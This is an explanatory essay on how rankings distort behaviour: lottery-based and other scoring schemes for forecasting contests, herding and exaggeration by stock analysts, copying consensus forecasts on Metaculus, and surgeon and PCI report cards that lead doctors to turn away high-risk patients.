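1. Subtract each forecaster's Brier score from 1, so that more points are better.
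2. Compare each forecaster's points with the average of everyone else's.
3. Start each of the n forecasters with an equal chance of 1/n, and raise or lower it according to that comparison.
4. Draw the winner at random using these chances.

The formula for the third step is:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own points − average points of the others)

The chances of winning always add up to 100%, and none is negative. Forecasters can't control other people's points, so they can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected points. They do that by being honest, because the Brier score is proper. Witkowski and colleagues took the idea of comparing each forecaster with the others' average from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which used it to set payments.

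In the lottery, the one forecaster who reports 71% when all ten believe 70% has a 10.06% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 9.86% chance if it does not, for an average of 9.999%. The exaggeration lowers the forecaster's chance of winning very slightly from 10%, whereas with an ordinary prize it raised the chance from 10% to 70%.

The lottery does this by making skill matter much less. Suppose three forecasters honestly report 90%, 70% and 50% for an event whose true probability is 90%.

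| Report | Lottery chance if the event happens | Lottery chance if it does not | Overall lottery chance | Overall chance if the best score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38.7% | 18.7% | 36.7% | 90% |
| 70% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 28.7% | 10% |

The best forecaster is still the most likely winner, but only by a small margin. The problem is worse in a large field, because the formula never gives anyone more than twice an equal share of the chance of winning. With 300 contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 1 in 150 chance. The basic version of ELF averages the chances over many questions, but this does not raise the limit.

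Witkowski and colleagues proved that, with one question and two forecasters, and under mild conditions, no other contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy can pick the better forecaster more often than the lottery does. Yet if the true probability is 90% and the two forecasters report 90% and 80%, the better one wins the lottery just 50.5% of the time.

With many questions, a second version called I-ELF does better. It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Contestants still do best by forecasting honestly, as long as they do not learn about one question from another, which rules out, for example, several questions that depend on the same election. The organizer must also wait until all the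 forecasts are in before drawing the lotteries, or contestants would know who was ahead.

I-ELF, the lottery method, may need a very large number of questions. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Frongillo and others on how many questions a contest needs to identify the best of n forecasters. The number grows in proportion to log n for an ordinary contest with honest contestants, and in proportion to n log n for I-ELF. If the field doubles from 300 to 600, the ordinary contest needs about 12% more questions, while I-ELF needs more than twice as many.

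### When the ordinary contest is nearly honest

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found that having many questions does not always lead contestants in an ordinary contest to report honestly, though many organizers assume it does. In their counterexample, one expert knows the true probability of every event, which is always either 10% or 90%, and the other contestants know nothing and say 50% every time. The expert will almost certainly win, and can lose only through a run of surprises. The expert can reduce that risk by reporting 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%.

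With 32 questions, an honest expert loses if ten or more events go against the odds, a chance of about 0.08%. An expert who hedges in this way loses only if thirteen or more do, a chance of less than 0.001%. Monroe and colleagues proved that hedging helps however many questions the contest has. But it barely improves the chance of winning and makes the forecasts much less useful, raising the expected Brier score per question from 0.09 to 0.13. An expert who cares even slightly about accuracy would have little reason to hedge.

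Monroe and colleagues also proved that two contestants will report approximately what they believe if three conditions hold. Each contestant's uncertainty about the difference between their final scores must have a standard deviation of at least 4 points, where a question is worth at most one point. This uncertainty must also be spread smoothly over the possible differences. The contestants must be closely enough matched that each expects to win roughly 20% to 80% of the time.

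Under these conditions, a single question can change the difference in scores by only a small part of its plausible range. Each extra hundredth of a point then adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, wherever it is earned. Maximizing the chance of winning therefore becomes nearly the same as maximizing the expected score, which honest reporting does. The theorem limits how far a report on any question can be from the contestant's belief, and this limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about 16 times as many.

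The conditions are hard to meet. If one contestant says 40% and the other says 60% on events whose true probability is 50%, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points per question. The standard deviation of the total difference would reach 4 points only after at least 400 such questions, and Aldous's contest has 100. Adding questions can also undermine the other conditions, because even a small difference in skill adds up over a long contest until the two contestants are no longer closely matched and the weaker one has almost no chance of winning.

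The proof covers only contests between two people. With more contestants, each has to beat the best of the others' scores, which is probably partly lucky, so even good forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues expect their guarantee to weaken quickly as contestants are added. But they conjecture that the ordinary contest will still usually pick one of the best forecasters if it has enough questions, even when contestants misreport. If so, exaggeration is less of a problem for an organizer who wants to hire a good forecaster than for one who wants to use the forecasts.

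### What organizers have tried

Most organizers still give the prize to the top scorer. A single large prize attracts attention, as Netflix's $1 million contest to predict movie ratings did, and is easier to pay than hundreds of small ones. Paying every forecaster according to a proper score would remove the reason to exaggerate, but Witkowski and colleagues say this is rare outside laboratories.

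Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used the lottery method or a related method from Frongillo and others, which adds random noise when choosing the winner. The related method needs far fewer questions but makes contestants only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues think the randomness itself deters organizers. A contestant with the best score might well object to losing a draw.

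Some organizers reward more than one person. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. Rewarding more people reduces the need for an extraordinary score, but contestants just below the cutoff still have a reason to gamble, and those well above it have a reason to hedge. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organizers show less of the leaderboard during a contest, since contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most to gain from misreporting.

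Srinivasan and colleagues propose to remove some of the luck instead. Suppose an event had a 5% chance and happened. A forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. Their method, WOMAC, compares each forecast with a combination of the other contestants' forecasts on the same question, using the combination that best matched the outcomes of the remaining questions. If that combination gives 4%, the forecaster who said 6% is off by only two percentage points.

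In tests on real forecasting data, WOMAC scores were better than ordinary scores at predicting how well people would do on other questions. Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium when the organizer scores forecasts against the true probabilities. They have not proved this for WOMAC itself, which can only estimate those probabilities from what the contestants report. If most contestants make the same mistake, a forecaster who avoids it will get a worse score than one who shares it.

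## When ranked forecasters follow the consensus and when they leave it

When only first place wins a prize, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. But most stock analysts and economists also have a reputation to protect, which can lead them to stay close to the consensus. An analyst can blame a mistake on bad luck only if many colleagues made it too. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives a less obvious reason for caution, which applies even to a forecaster with no colleagues. It compares the effect of this reason with that of a contest, using the same basic model for both.

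### One forecast under three incentives

Suppose that everyone who follows a company expects it to earn $2.00 a share, based on public information. One analyst has also talked to the company's suppliers, and this private evidence alone points to $2.40. The private evidence may be misleading, so the analyst's best estimate lies between the two figures:

best estimate = w × private figure + (1 − w) × shared expectation

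The weight w depends on how reliable the private evidence is. Ottaviani and Sørensen measure reliability by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and w is the private precision divided by the sum of the private and public precisions. If the two precisions are equal, w is 0.5 and the best estimate is $2.20. An analyst whose reward depends only on the size of their errors should publish that estimate.

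Suppose the analyst wants clients to believe that the private evidence was good. Clients who expect honesty can infer a private figure of $2.40 from a forecast of $2.20, and they will later judge the analyst by how close that figure was to the company's reported earnings. The analyst expects earnings of $2.20, so $2.40 will probably look too high. The analyst would look better informed if clients thought the private figure had been $2.20. An honest analyst with that figure would forecast $2.10, so this analyst publishes $2.10. This is herding, because the analyst reduces the weight on the private evidence from w to w², or from 0.5 to 0.25.

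A contest has the opposite effect. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, a very large number of forecasters compete, and those who are exactly right share the prize. Forecasts cluster around $2.00, so a winner close to that figure shares with many others. An analyst who moves slightly above $2.20 faces noticeably fewer rivals and is almost as likely to be right, because the bell curve of likely outcomes peaks at $2.20 and is nearly flat there.

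If all the rivals were honest, the analyst would do best to publish the full $2.40. But the rivals have the same incentive to exaggerate, and as their forecasts spread out, each forecaster gains less by moving further from the consensus. In equilibrium, with private precision t and public precision n, each gives private information a weight of (√(t² + 4nt) − t) ÷ 2n, which is about 0.62 when the two precisions are equal.

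| What the analyst wants | Weight on private figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 0.50 | $2.20 |
| To look well informed to clients who expect honesty | 0.25 | $2.10 |
| To win a large contest | 0.62 | $2.25 |

The forecast of $2.10 helps the analyst only if clients take it at face value. Clients who know that analysts shade their forecasts will correct for it, which gives the analyst a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that there is no stable outcome in which forecasts reveal the exact private figure. In the simplest stable outcome, the analyst reveals only whether the figure is above or below $2.00. If earnings typically differ from the shared expectation by 40 cents, clients would treat "above" as a forecast of about $2.23, whether the private figure was $2.05 or $2.80. Such forecasts are no longer biased toward the consensus, but they contain less information.

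A published accuracy score can remove one reason to herd if clients commit in advance to judging analysts by the size of their errors. But if the publisher turns the scores into a ranking and the rewards go mostly to the top, analysts have a reason to exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

The result also assumes that analysts know no more about their own ability than clients do. Well-informed analysts rightly give more weight to their private evidence, so their forecasts tend to be further from the shared expectation. Analysts who know they are good may exaggerate how far they differ from it to show their ability, even without a contest. That may be why, in studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus and older fund managers invested more boldly.

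### Whether stock analysts herd

Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence of herding. Forecasts of economic growth vary less from year to year than growth itself does. This would be true even if every forecast were honest, because nobody can forecast the surprises, but Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes it for herding.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied which analysts lose their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for making inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for making forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. According to Yin and Zhang's summary of the study, inexperienced analysts also made fewer bold forecasts.

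New analysts therefore have a good reason to herd, but this doesn't prove that they do. They may have less private information, in which case their honest forecasts would also be close to the consensus.

In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classified a forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They classified all others as herding. If an analyst had previously forecast $1.90 and the consensus was $2.00, a new forecast of $2.05 would be bold and one of $1.95 would be herding.

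In data from 1989 to 1998, Clement and Tse found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger broker. Analysts who covered many industries were less likely to be bold. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. The size of a revision was a better guide to the remaining error for herding revisions than for bold ones, which suggests that herding analysts had not used all of their information.

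But this classification does not compare a forecast with what the analyst believed. An analyst who gets slightly good news and honestly raises a forecast from $1.90 to $1.95 counts as herding. One who publishes $2.20 counts as bold, whether they believe the figure is $2.20 or $2.05.

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced a test that comes closer to measuring misreporting. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann, who applied it to forecasts of housing construction, explain the logic. An honest forecast should turn out too high about half the time and too low about half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. If analysts herd, forecasts above the consensus will be too high less than half the time, because the analysts have moved them down toward it. If analysts exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, those forecasts will be too high more than half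 the time.

In the example of the company expected to earn $2.00, with the same 40-cent variation, the honest forecast of $2.20 would be too high 50% of the time, compared with 36% for the herding forecast of $2.10 and 57% for the contest forecast of $2.25. Researchers can use how often thousands of forecasts turn out too high to tell which of these an analyst is doing, but they can't tell from a single forecast.

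Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts went too far beyond the consensus in the direction of their private information, a pattern the researchers call anti-herding. Their test allows for several things that could produce a false result, including information shared among analysts, industry-wide surprises and general optimism. A recession, for example, makes almost every forecast too high at once, and a simple count would include these as many separate mistakes.

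This result is consistent with Clement and Tse's finding that bold forecasts are more accurate, because a moderately exaggerated forecast can still be more accurate than one that leaves out private information. In the same example, the typical error (root mean square) is 28 cents for the honest forecast, 29 cents for the exaggerated one, 30 cents for the herding forecast of $2.10, and 35 cents for a forecast of $2.00 that ignores the private evidence. A reader choosing between a bold forecast and a timid one may do well to pick the bold one and move it slightly back toward the consensus.

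Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts give their private information too much weight on average, and more so when their forecast is more favorable than the consensus. A contest for accuracy cannot easily explain that difference, because it rewards exaggeration in both directions. Analysts may also want to please the companies they cover or persuade clients to buy shares. Since these studies do not compare analysts who face a ranking with analysts who don't, some of the exaggeration could be ordinary overconfidence.

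Analysts do seem to herd when they recommend stocks. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) found that share prices react more when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves toward it. This is what we would expect if analysts are reluctant to leave the consensus and do so only when they have strong evidence. Recommendations may differ from earnings forecasts in this respect because clients judge the two differently. A company's reported earnings show which forecast was closest, but there is no fixed date on which clients learn whether a recommendation to buy was right, so they have to rely more on their general impression of the analyst.

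### Forecasters who are behind

An analyst's position during the year can also change the incentive to follow the consensus. Yin and Zhang reasoned that analysts who are behind cannot catch up by publishing the same forecasts as everyone else, while those who are ahead want to keep their place. They cite research by Kadous and others suggesting that a bold forecast improved investors' opinion of an analyst more when it was right and damaged it more when it was wrong.

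Yin and Zhang tested this with forecasts from 1991 to 2007, using Clement and Tse's definition of a bold forecast. They ranked analysts by accuracy partway through the year, both against others covering the same industry and against colleagues at the same firm, who compete for a shared bonus pool. They then looked at whose forecasts became bolder in the rest of the year. After accounting for how bold each analyst already was, they found that the odds of becoming bolder were about 15–25% lower for the highest-ranked analyst than for the lowest-ranked one. If the lowest-ranked analyst had a 50% chance of becoming bolder, the highest-ranked analyst would have a 43–46% chance.

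The difference was modest, but it varied as one would expect if analysts were trying to catch up. It was larger when less of the year remained and when markets were busy, which is when the gap in pay between winners and losers is widest. It was also larger for inexperienced analysts, although Hong and colleagues found that bold forecasts put new analysts' jobs at greater risk. An analyst who is last and expects the lowest-ranked person to lose their job gains nothing by herding, because they would stay last.

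Yin and Zhang also found that an increase in boldness carried less information when it came from trailing analysts than from leading ones. Some of the trailing analysts may have been gambling. Trailing analysts may also have been less skilled, so that even their sincere departures from the consensus were less informative. Either way, an investor should give less weight to a sudden bold forecast from an analyst who is having a bad year.

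Experiments can separate the effect of being ranked from differences in skill. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they were ranked, even when the ranking did not affect their pay. Students took more risk only when the ranking affected their pay. The effect on professionals remained when the researchers described the task in abstract terms instead of as an investment, and when the returns went to the participants' families.

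An earlier experiment by Dijk and others, which Jung and colleagues describe, found a similar pattern. Participants who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead preferred assets that usually protect a lead but occasionally lose a lot. The experiments show that professionals may gamble to improve their rank even when the ranking carries no prize. Because participants chose investments and did not publish forecasts, the experiments do not show that a ranking makes people misreport what they believe.

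### After an analyst wins

Winning a title may also change how an analyst forecasts. In a 2019 draft, Jung and colleagues compared analysts who came third in the *Institutional Investor* poll with those who came fourth. They counted only the top three as All-Stars, so analysts in fourth place just missed the title. Analysts do not know their scores before the magazine publishes the results and cannot tell how many votes they need, so chance largely determines which of two analysts with nearly the same score wins the title.

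The researchers used results from 849 yearly industry contests to compare pairs of analysts with very close scores. This comparison is much better than one between All-Stars and everyone else. In the year before each vote, the future winners and the near-winners did not differ detectably in their forecast errors, their boldness or how often they issued forecasts.

After the vote, the winners' forecasts were about 17 cents a share more optimistic than the near-winners', and their average error was about 11 cents larger. The winners also issued more forecasts and bolder ones, and share prices responded more strongly to their revisions.

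The larger error calls for some caution because a few very large errors strongly affected the average. In the draft's data, about half of the forecasts were within 12 cents of the company's actual earnings, but the average error was more than 50 cents.

The study has since appeared in *Management Science* as *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* (2025). Jung, Lu and colleagues again report that winners make more optimistic forecasts and that the market reacts more strongly to their revisions. They add that winners make more optimistic recommendations, get higher priority in companies' earnings calls and have better careers. But their summary no longer mentions lower accuracy or greater boldness. The increase in optimism is therefore the more reliable finding, and the loss of accuracy deserves little weight.

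Analysts can benefit from optimism because their employers earn commissions when clients trade. Any client can act on advice to buy a stock, but clients can sell only a limited number of shares. Analysts normally restrain their optimism because they lose credibility if they are too optimistic too often. Jung and colleagues think the title lets analysts be more optimistic before their reputation suffers.

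Winners did not seem to lose votes over their optimism. In the 2019 draft, 56% of the analysts who placed third were in the top three again the next year, compared with 37% of those who placed fourth. Winning may itself attract votes, so this does not show that clients liked the optimism.

Clients' votes decide the award, so the comparison measures the effect of gaining status. Analysts who won a ranking based on accuracy might behave differently, because an overly optimistic forecast would directly lower their score the following year.

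Analysts could become bolder after winning an All-Star title even though Yin and Zhang found that leading analysts are less likely to do so. An analyst who is ahead partway through the year can still lose that lead, while a new All-Star has already won and has a title that makes it easier to find another job if a bold forecast goes wrong.

### Errors that readers can correct

Clients may prefer an analyst with larger errors if the errors are predictable. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always 5 cents too low, while another's are 3 cents too high half the time and 3 cents too low the other half. The second analyst is more accurate and would rank higher. But a client who knows both records can add 5 cents to the first analyst's forecast and get the exact figure. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* (Hilary and Hsu, 2013) studies analysts who give up some accuracy for this consistency.

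An accuracy ranking penalizes such analysts even though their forecasts may be more useful. Readers can sometimes undo exaggeration in the same way. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, a reader who knows that analysts put a weight of 0.62 on their private evidence can work back from the published $2.25 to the honest $2.20. But the reader has to know what the analyst was trying to achieve, which a table of average errors doesn't show.

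### Copying the community forecast

Following the consensus on a public forecasting site takes no skill. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast, and once the site displays it, anyone can enter the same number. Copying it can earn a good peer score, because that score compares each user with the average of everyone else.

Suppose three users give an event a 50%, 70% and 90% chance, so the community forecast is 70%. A fourth user who copies it earns about 3 points if the event happens and about 20 if it doesn't. The copier gains either way because, under the logarithmic rule, a bad forecast loses more points than a good one equally far from the community forecast gains. If the event doesn't happen, for example, the user who said 90% loses far more than the user who said 50% gains.

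A user who entered the average of everyone's probabilities on a yes-or-no question would always score at least as well as the others did on average. The community forecast is a form of median, so copying it doesn't guarantee this, but the result is usually similar. Copying can therefore lift a user above many people who studied the questions. It is unlikely to put anyone at the top, because a user who knows something the community has missed can do better.

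Metaculus limits this by hiding the community forecast for a time after a question opens. A user who waits to see it gets no points for that period, which still counts toward their average score.

Copiers gain less on Good Judgment Open, because it compares users with the median score instead of the average. On a yes-or-no question, the user with the median forecast also has the median score. In the example, the copier would tie with the user who said 70% and gain nothing. Both sites use proper scoring rules, but whether a copier gains depends on whether the site uses the average or the median.

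Copying also affects people who rely on the consensus. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examines forecasts of 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements by 471 companies between March 2012 and July 2014. Users of the forecasting website could look at other people's forecasts before entering their own. Those who did gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate.

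Both effects occur because a user who moves toward the consensus benefits from what others know but contributes less new information. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence and nine of them copy the first, the average of their forecasts reflects only the first person's evidence.

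## How surgeon scorecards affect which patients get operations

Surgeons can improve their rank by choosing whom to operate on, because published death rates include only patients who had the operation. This differs from analysts and forecasters, who can improve their rank by publishing something other than what they believe.

### When refusing a patient helps the score

In the earlier example, New York's risk formula predicted 4.4 deaths in a surgeon's 200 operations, and the statewide death rate was 2.2%. If the surgeon also expects 4.4 deaths, they can expect a risk-adjusted rate of 2.2%. Then another patient needs a bypass. The formula puts this patient's chance of dying at 10%, but the surgeon thinks it is 20% because the patient's diabetes is unusually severe and the form records only that the patient has the disease.

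| Surgeon's decision and the result | Expected deaths (formula) | Deaths | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.20% |
| Accepts, average over both results | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.25% |
| Accepts, and the patient survives | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.15% |
| Accepts, and the patient dies | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.64% |

On average, accepting the patient raises the surgeon's rate by only 0.05 percentage points. It rises because the surgeon's estimate of the patient's risk is twice the formula's, while the surgeon's other patients die about as often as the formula predicts. If the true risk were 10%, as the formula estimates, accepting the patient would leave the anticipated rate at 2.2%.

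But the surgeon might refuse even then. The patient would still have a one-in-ten chance of dying, which would raise the surgeon's published rate to 2.64%, while survival would lower it only to 2.15%. A surgeon with more to lose from a bad rating than to gain from a good one has a reason to avoid that gamble. An ordinary patient with a 2.2% risk would raise the rate slightly more by dying, but is far less likely to die. A better formula can remove the incentive to refuse patients because of unmeasured risk, but not the fear of what a single death would do to the rate.

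*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) describes both of these incentives and a third, which is for weak surgeons to avoid very ill patients. The difference between good and weak surgeons may be greatest with these patients. A weak surgeon who operates only on healthier patients will have results close to a good surgeon's, and the two will be hard to tell apart on a report card based on a few hundred operations.

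### Report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

Dranove and colleagues tested whether bypass report cards changed who got surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, which both introduced them in the early 1990s. To include people whom surgeons turned away, the researchers also followed about 1.77 million elderly Medicare patients who entered a hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had an operation. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little control over who is in this group.

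The researchers compared changes in the two states with those in all other states, and then with those in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey alone. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission, and checked the results using the number of days they had spent in the hospital.

| Change in patients' previous-year hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
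|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

By this measure, heart attack patients became sicker at about the same pace everywhere, while bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards. After adjusting for hospital characteristics, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards lowered the average severity of illness among bypass patients by about 4–5%.

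After scorecards were published, heart attack patients' overall chance of getting a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. The entire increase was among patients who had not been in the hospital during the year before their heart attack. The sicker patients who had been in the hospital were no more likely to get a bypass, and they became about 1.6 points less likely to have angioplasty (opening a blocked artery with a small balloon), compared with an average of 8.8%. Both groups became less likely to have a bypass or angioplasty within a day of reaching the hospital.

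The report cards also seem to have changed where the sickest patients went. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more similar in how ill they were, and teaching hospitals treated more of the very ill ones. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before. Dranove and colleagues considered this shift a benefit because they used teaching hospitals as a stand-in for good hospitals.

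Sicker patients nevertheless did worse. The share who returned to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points; the average among all heart attack patients was 9.4%. The share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.4 points. The evidence on deaths was weaker, since they rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but didn't clearly change in another. Healthier patients did slightly better, as fewer of them returned with heart failure.

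Hospital costs in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4% on average, and slightly more for sicker patients, but the increase was not statistically significant when the comparison used only the three nearby states. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

They also found that the same report cards looked successful when they studied only patients who had a bypass. Among these patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, which they attributed to the shift toward healthier patients. Peterson and colleagues had found a similar improvement.

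The illness measure is the study's weakest part, and *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) notes that several researchers have criticized it. The measure counted people with severe heart disease as healthy if they had stayed out of the hospital the previous year, and about 70% of the heart attack patients had no hospital costs that year.

The harm is also surprisingly large given the size of the change in treatment. Even if every sicker patient who missed an angioplasty had returned with heart failure, that would not explain the whole 2-point rise. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care explain the rest, but they could not observe all of those changes. Only two states adopted report cards, so something else that happened there could also have contributed. The shift of surgery toward healthier patients is therefore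 better established than how much harm it did.

### What surgeons said

In a 1997 survey by Burack and colleagues, 62% of the New York heart surgeons who responded said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the report cards. (Shahian and colleagues cite 67%, but the figure in the survey's abstract is 62%.) Surgeons also said they were more likely to refuse a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The state did not publish death rates for aortic tears, so the difference suggests that surgeons were reacting to publication and not just to the danger of the operation.

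In Pennsylvania, Schneider and Epstein found that 63% of heart surgeons were less willing to operate on very ill patients after report cards began, and 59% of cardiologists had more trouble finding surgeons for these patients.

Surgeons who dislike report cards have a reason to exaggerate these effects. The New York figure of 62% is also a share of surgeons, not of patients. The state had about 190 bypass surgeons in the late 1990s. If 62% of them each refused one patient a year, they would refuse about 120 in total. By comparison, New York surgeons operated on 1,391 patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5% in 1992. Many surgeons had refused more than one patient, so the total could be well above 120. But some of those patients may have found another surgeon, and patients turned away by a weak surgeon could end up with a better one. Burack and colleagues found that surgeons with less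 than ten years' experience or fewer than 100 operations a year were more likely to refuse patients.

### Whether better surgeons took the sickest patients

*Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* (Glance and colleagues, 2008) studied 189 surgeons who treated more than 50,000 bypass patients in New York between 1997 and 1999. It found no sign that high-quality surgeons avoided high-risk patients. Riskier patients were more likely to have a surgeon with a low ratio of deaths to expected deaths, even within the same hospital.

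But the difference was small. For each 10-point increase in a patient's predicted risk, such as from 5% to 15%, the surgeon's ratio was 0.034 lower. With a statewide death rate of 2.2%, that is the difference between risk-adjusted rates of 2.20% and about 2.13%.

The study also measured surgeons' quality from the deaths of the patients they accepted. A surgeon who accepts patients with high recorded risk but refuses those with risks the formula misses will have fewer deaths than it predicts, and so look both skilled and willing to take difficult cases. The study shows that surgeons with good scores did not avoid recorded risk, but it can't show whether they avoided the risks the formula misses.

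There is some evidence from California that patients moved between hospitals after report cards came out. Shahian and colleagues describe work by Romano and others, who found that hospitals with unusually high death rates then operated on healthier patients. The expected death rate for these hospitals' patients fell by about a quarter, while the statewide expected rate stayed about the same. The hospitals may have refused risky patients, or cardiologists may have sent those patients elsewhere, but the stable statewide rate suggests that many of them still had surgery.

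Several other studies found that bypass patients did not become healthier overall. In New York, operations on patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5% rose by 73% between 1990 and 1992, while operations on low-risk patients rose by 11%. Bridgewater and others found that the expected death rate of bypass patients in northwest England rose from 3.0% to 3.5% between 1997 and 2005, as hospitals and then surgeons began to publish their results.

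These findings seem to contradict those of Dranove and colleagues, but they are based only on patients who had surgery and on the risks that hospitals recorded for them. Recorded risk can rise because hospitals fill in more of the form, and it can stay the same while surgeons refuse patients whose worst problems are not on the form. The number of high-risk operations can also rise even if a smaller share of the high-risk people who need surgery get it. Dranove and colleagues avoided these problems by following heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery and measuring illness by past hospital costs, but those costs are a crude measure of how dangerous surgery would be.

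The two studies may also have reached different results because they cover different periods. Dranove and colleagues studied the first few years of report cards, when patients and doctors were still adjusting, while Glance and colleagues started with 1997. By then cardiologists may have learned which surgeons would take difficult cases. Both studies could be right if report cards first led surgeons to refuse sick patients and later led cardiologists to send those patients to better surgeons.

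Werner and others used records from New York and other states to study who got bypass surgery. According to Shahian and colleagues, Werner's team found that after New York introduced report cards, the gap in bypass rates widened by 2.0 percentage points between white and black patients and by 3.4 points between white and Hispanic patients. The margins of error were wide, from 0.7 to 3.4 points for black patients and from 0.8 to 5.9 for Hispanic patients. Surgeons may have assumed that black and Hispanic patients had more risks that the formula would miss, such as poor care after leaving the hospital, but the change in the gap alone doesn't show what surgeons were thinking.

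Mukamel and colleagues found little difference between black and white patients in how they used the report cards to choose a surgeon. But they studied only people who had a bypass, so their study left out patients who found no surgeon willing to operate.

### Artery-opening procedures

Shahian and colleagues reviewed the research and found much stronger evidence of refusals for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) than for bypass surgery. In PCI, a cardiologist threads a thin tube into a blocked heart artery and opens it, usually with a balloon and a metal mesh called a stent. New York began publishing death rates for PCI in 1992.

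*The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) puts the death rate for PCI patients at about 0.6% for planned procedures, nearly 5% for the most serious type of heart attack, and over 40% for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to pump enough blood. Even if the formula predicts these risks perfectly, one patient in shock adds about as much chance variation to a cardiologist's number of deaths as 40 planned patients do. If the cardiologist doesn't perform the procedure, the patient may well die, but the death won't count in the published PCI results.

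*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared heart attack patients on Medicare in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published PCI death rates, with those in seven nearby states that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had PCI, compared with 42.7% in the others. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, 41.5% had PCI in the reporting states and 46.7% in the others.

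States differ in many ways, so the more useful evidence comes from Massachusetts, which began publishing results partway through the period.

| Share of patients who had PCI | Before Massachusetts began reporting | After |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks, Massachusetts | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| All heart attacks, states without reporting | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, Massachusetts | 44.2% | 43.9% |
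| Shock or cardiac arrest, states without reporting | 36.6% | 44.8% |

PCI became more common in other states but stayed about as common in Massachusetts. If publication had an effect, it kept Massachusetts doctors from expanding treatment. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, Massachusetts started with a much higher PCI rate, so some of the difference in growth may be other states catching up.

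McCabe and others studied four busy Massachusetts hospitals that the state had named as having unusually high death rates after PCI. Shahian and colleagues report that the predicted risk of these hospitals' PCI patients then fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. The fall came from less urgent patients, and the researchers found no clear change among patients in shock or with the most serious heart attacks. Doctors have more time to turn down less urgent cases. But the study included only patients who had PCI, so it could have missed emergency patients who never got it.

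In a survey by Narins and others, 79% of the New York cardiologists who responded said the reports influenced whether they offered PCI to high-risk patients.

Researchers disagree about whether fewer procedures led to more deaths. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall heart attack deaths between states with and without reporting. But in the American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015), Waldo and others found that the odds of dying in the hospital were 21% higher in New York and Massachusetts than in six nearby states without reporting. Compared with the nonreporting states, the odds in those two states were 29% lower for patients who had PCI and 30% higher for those who did not.

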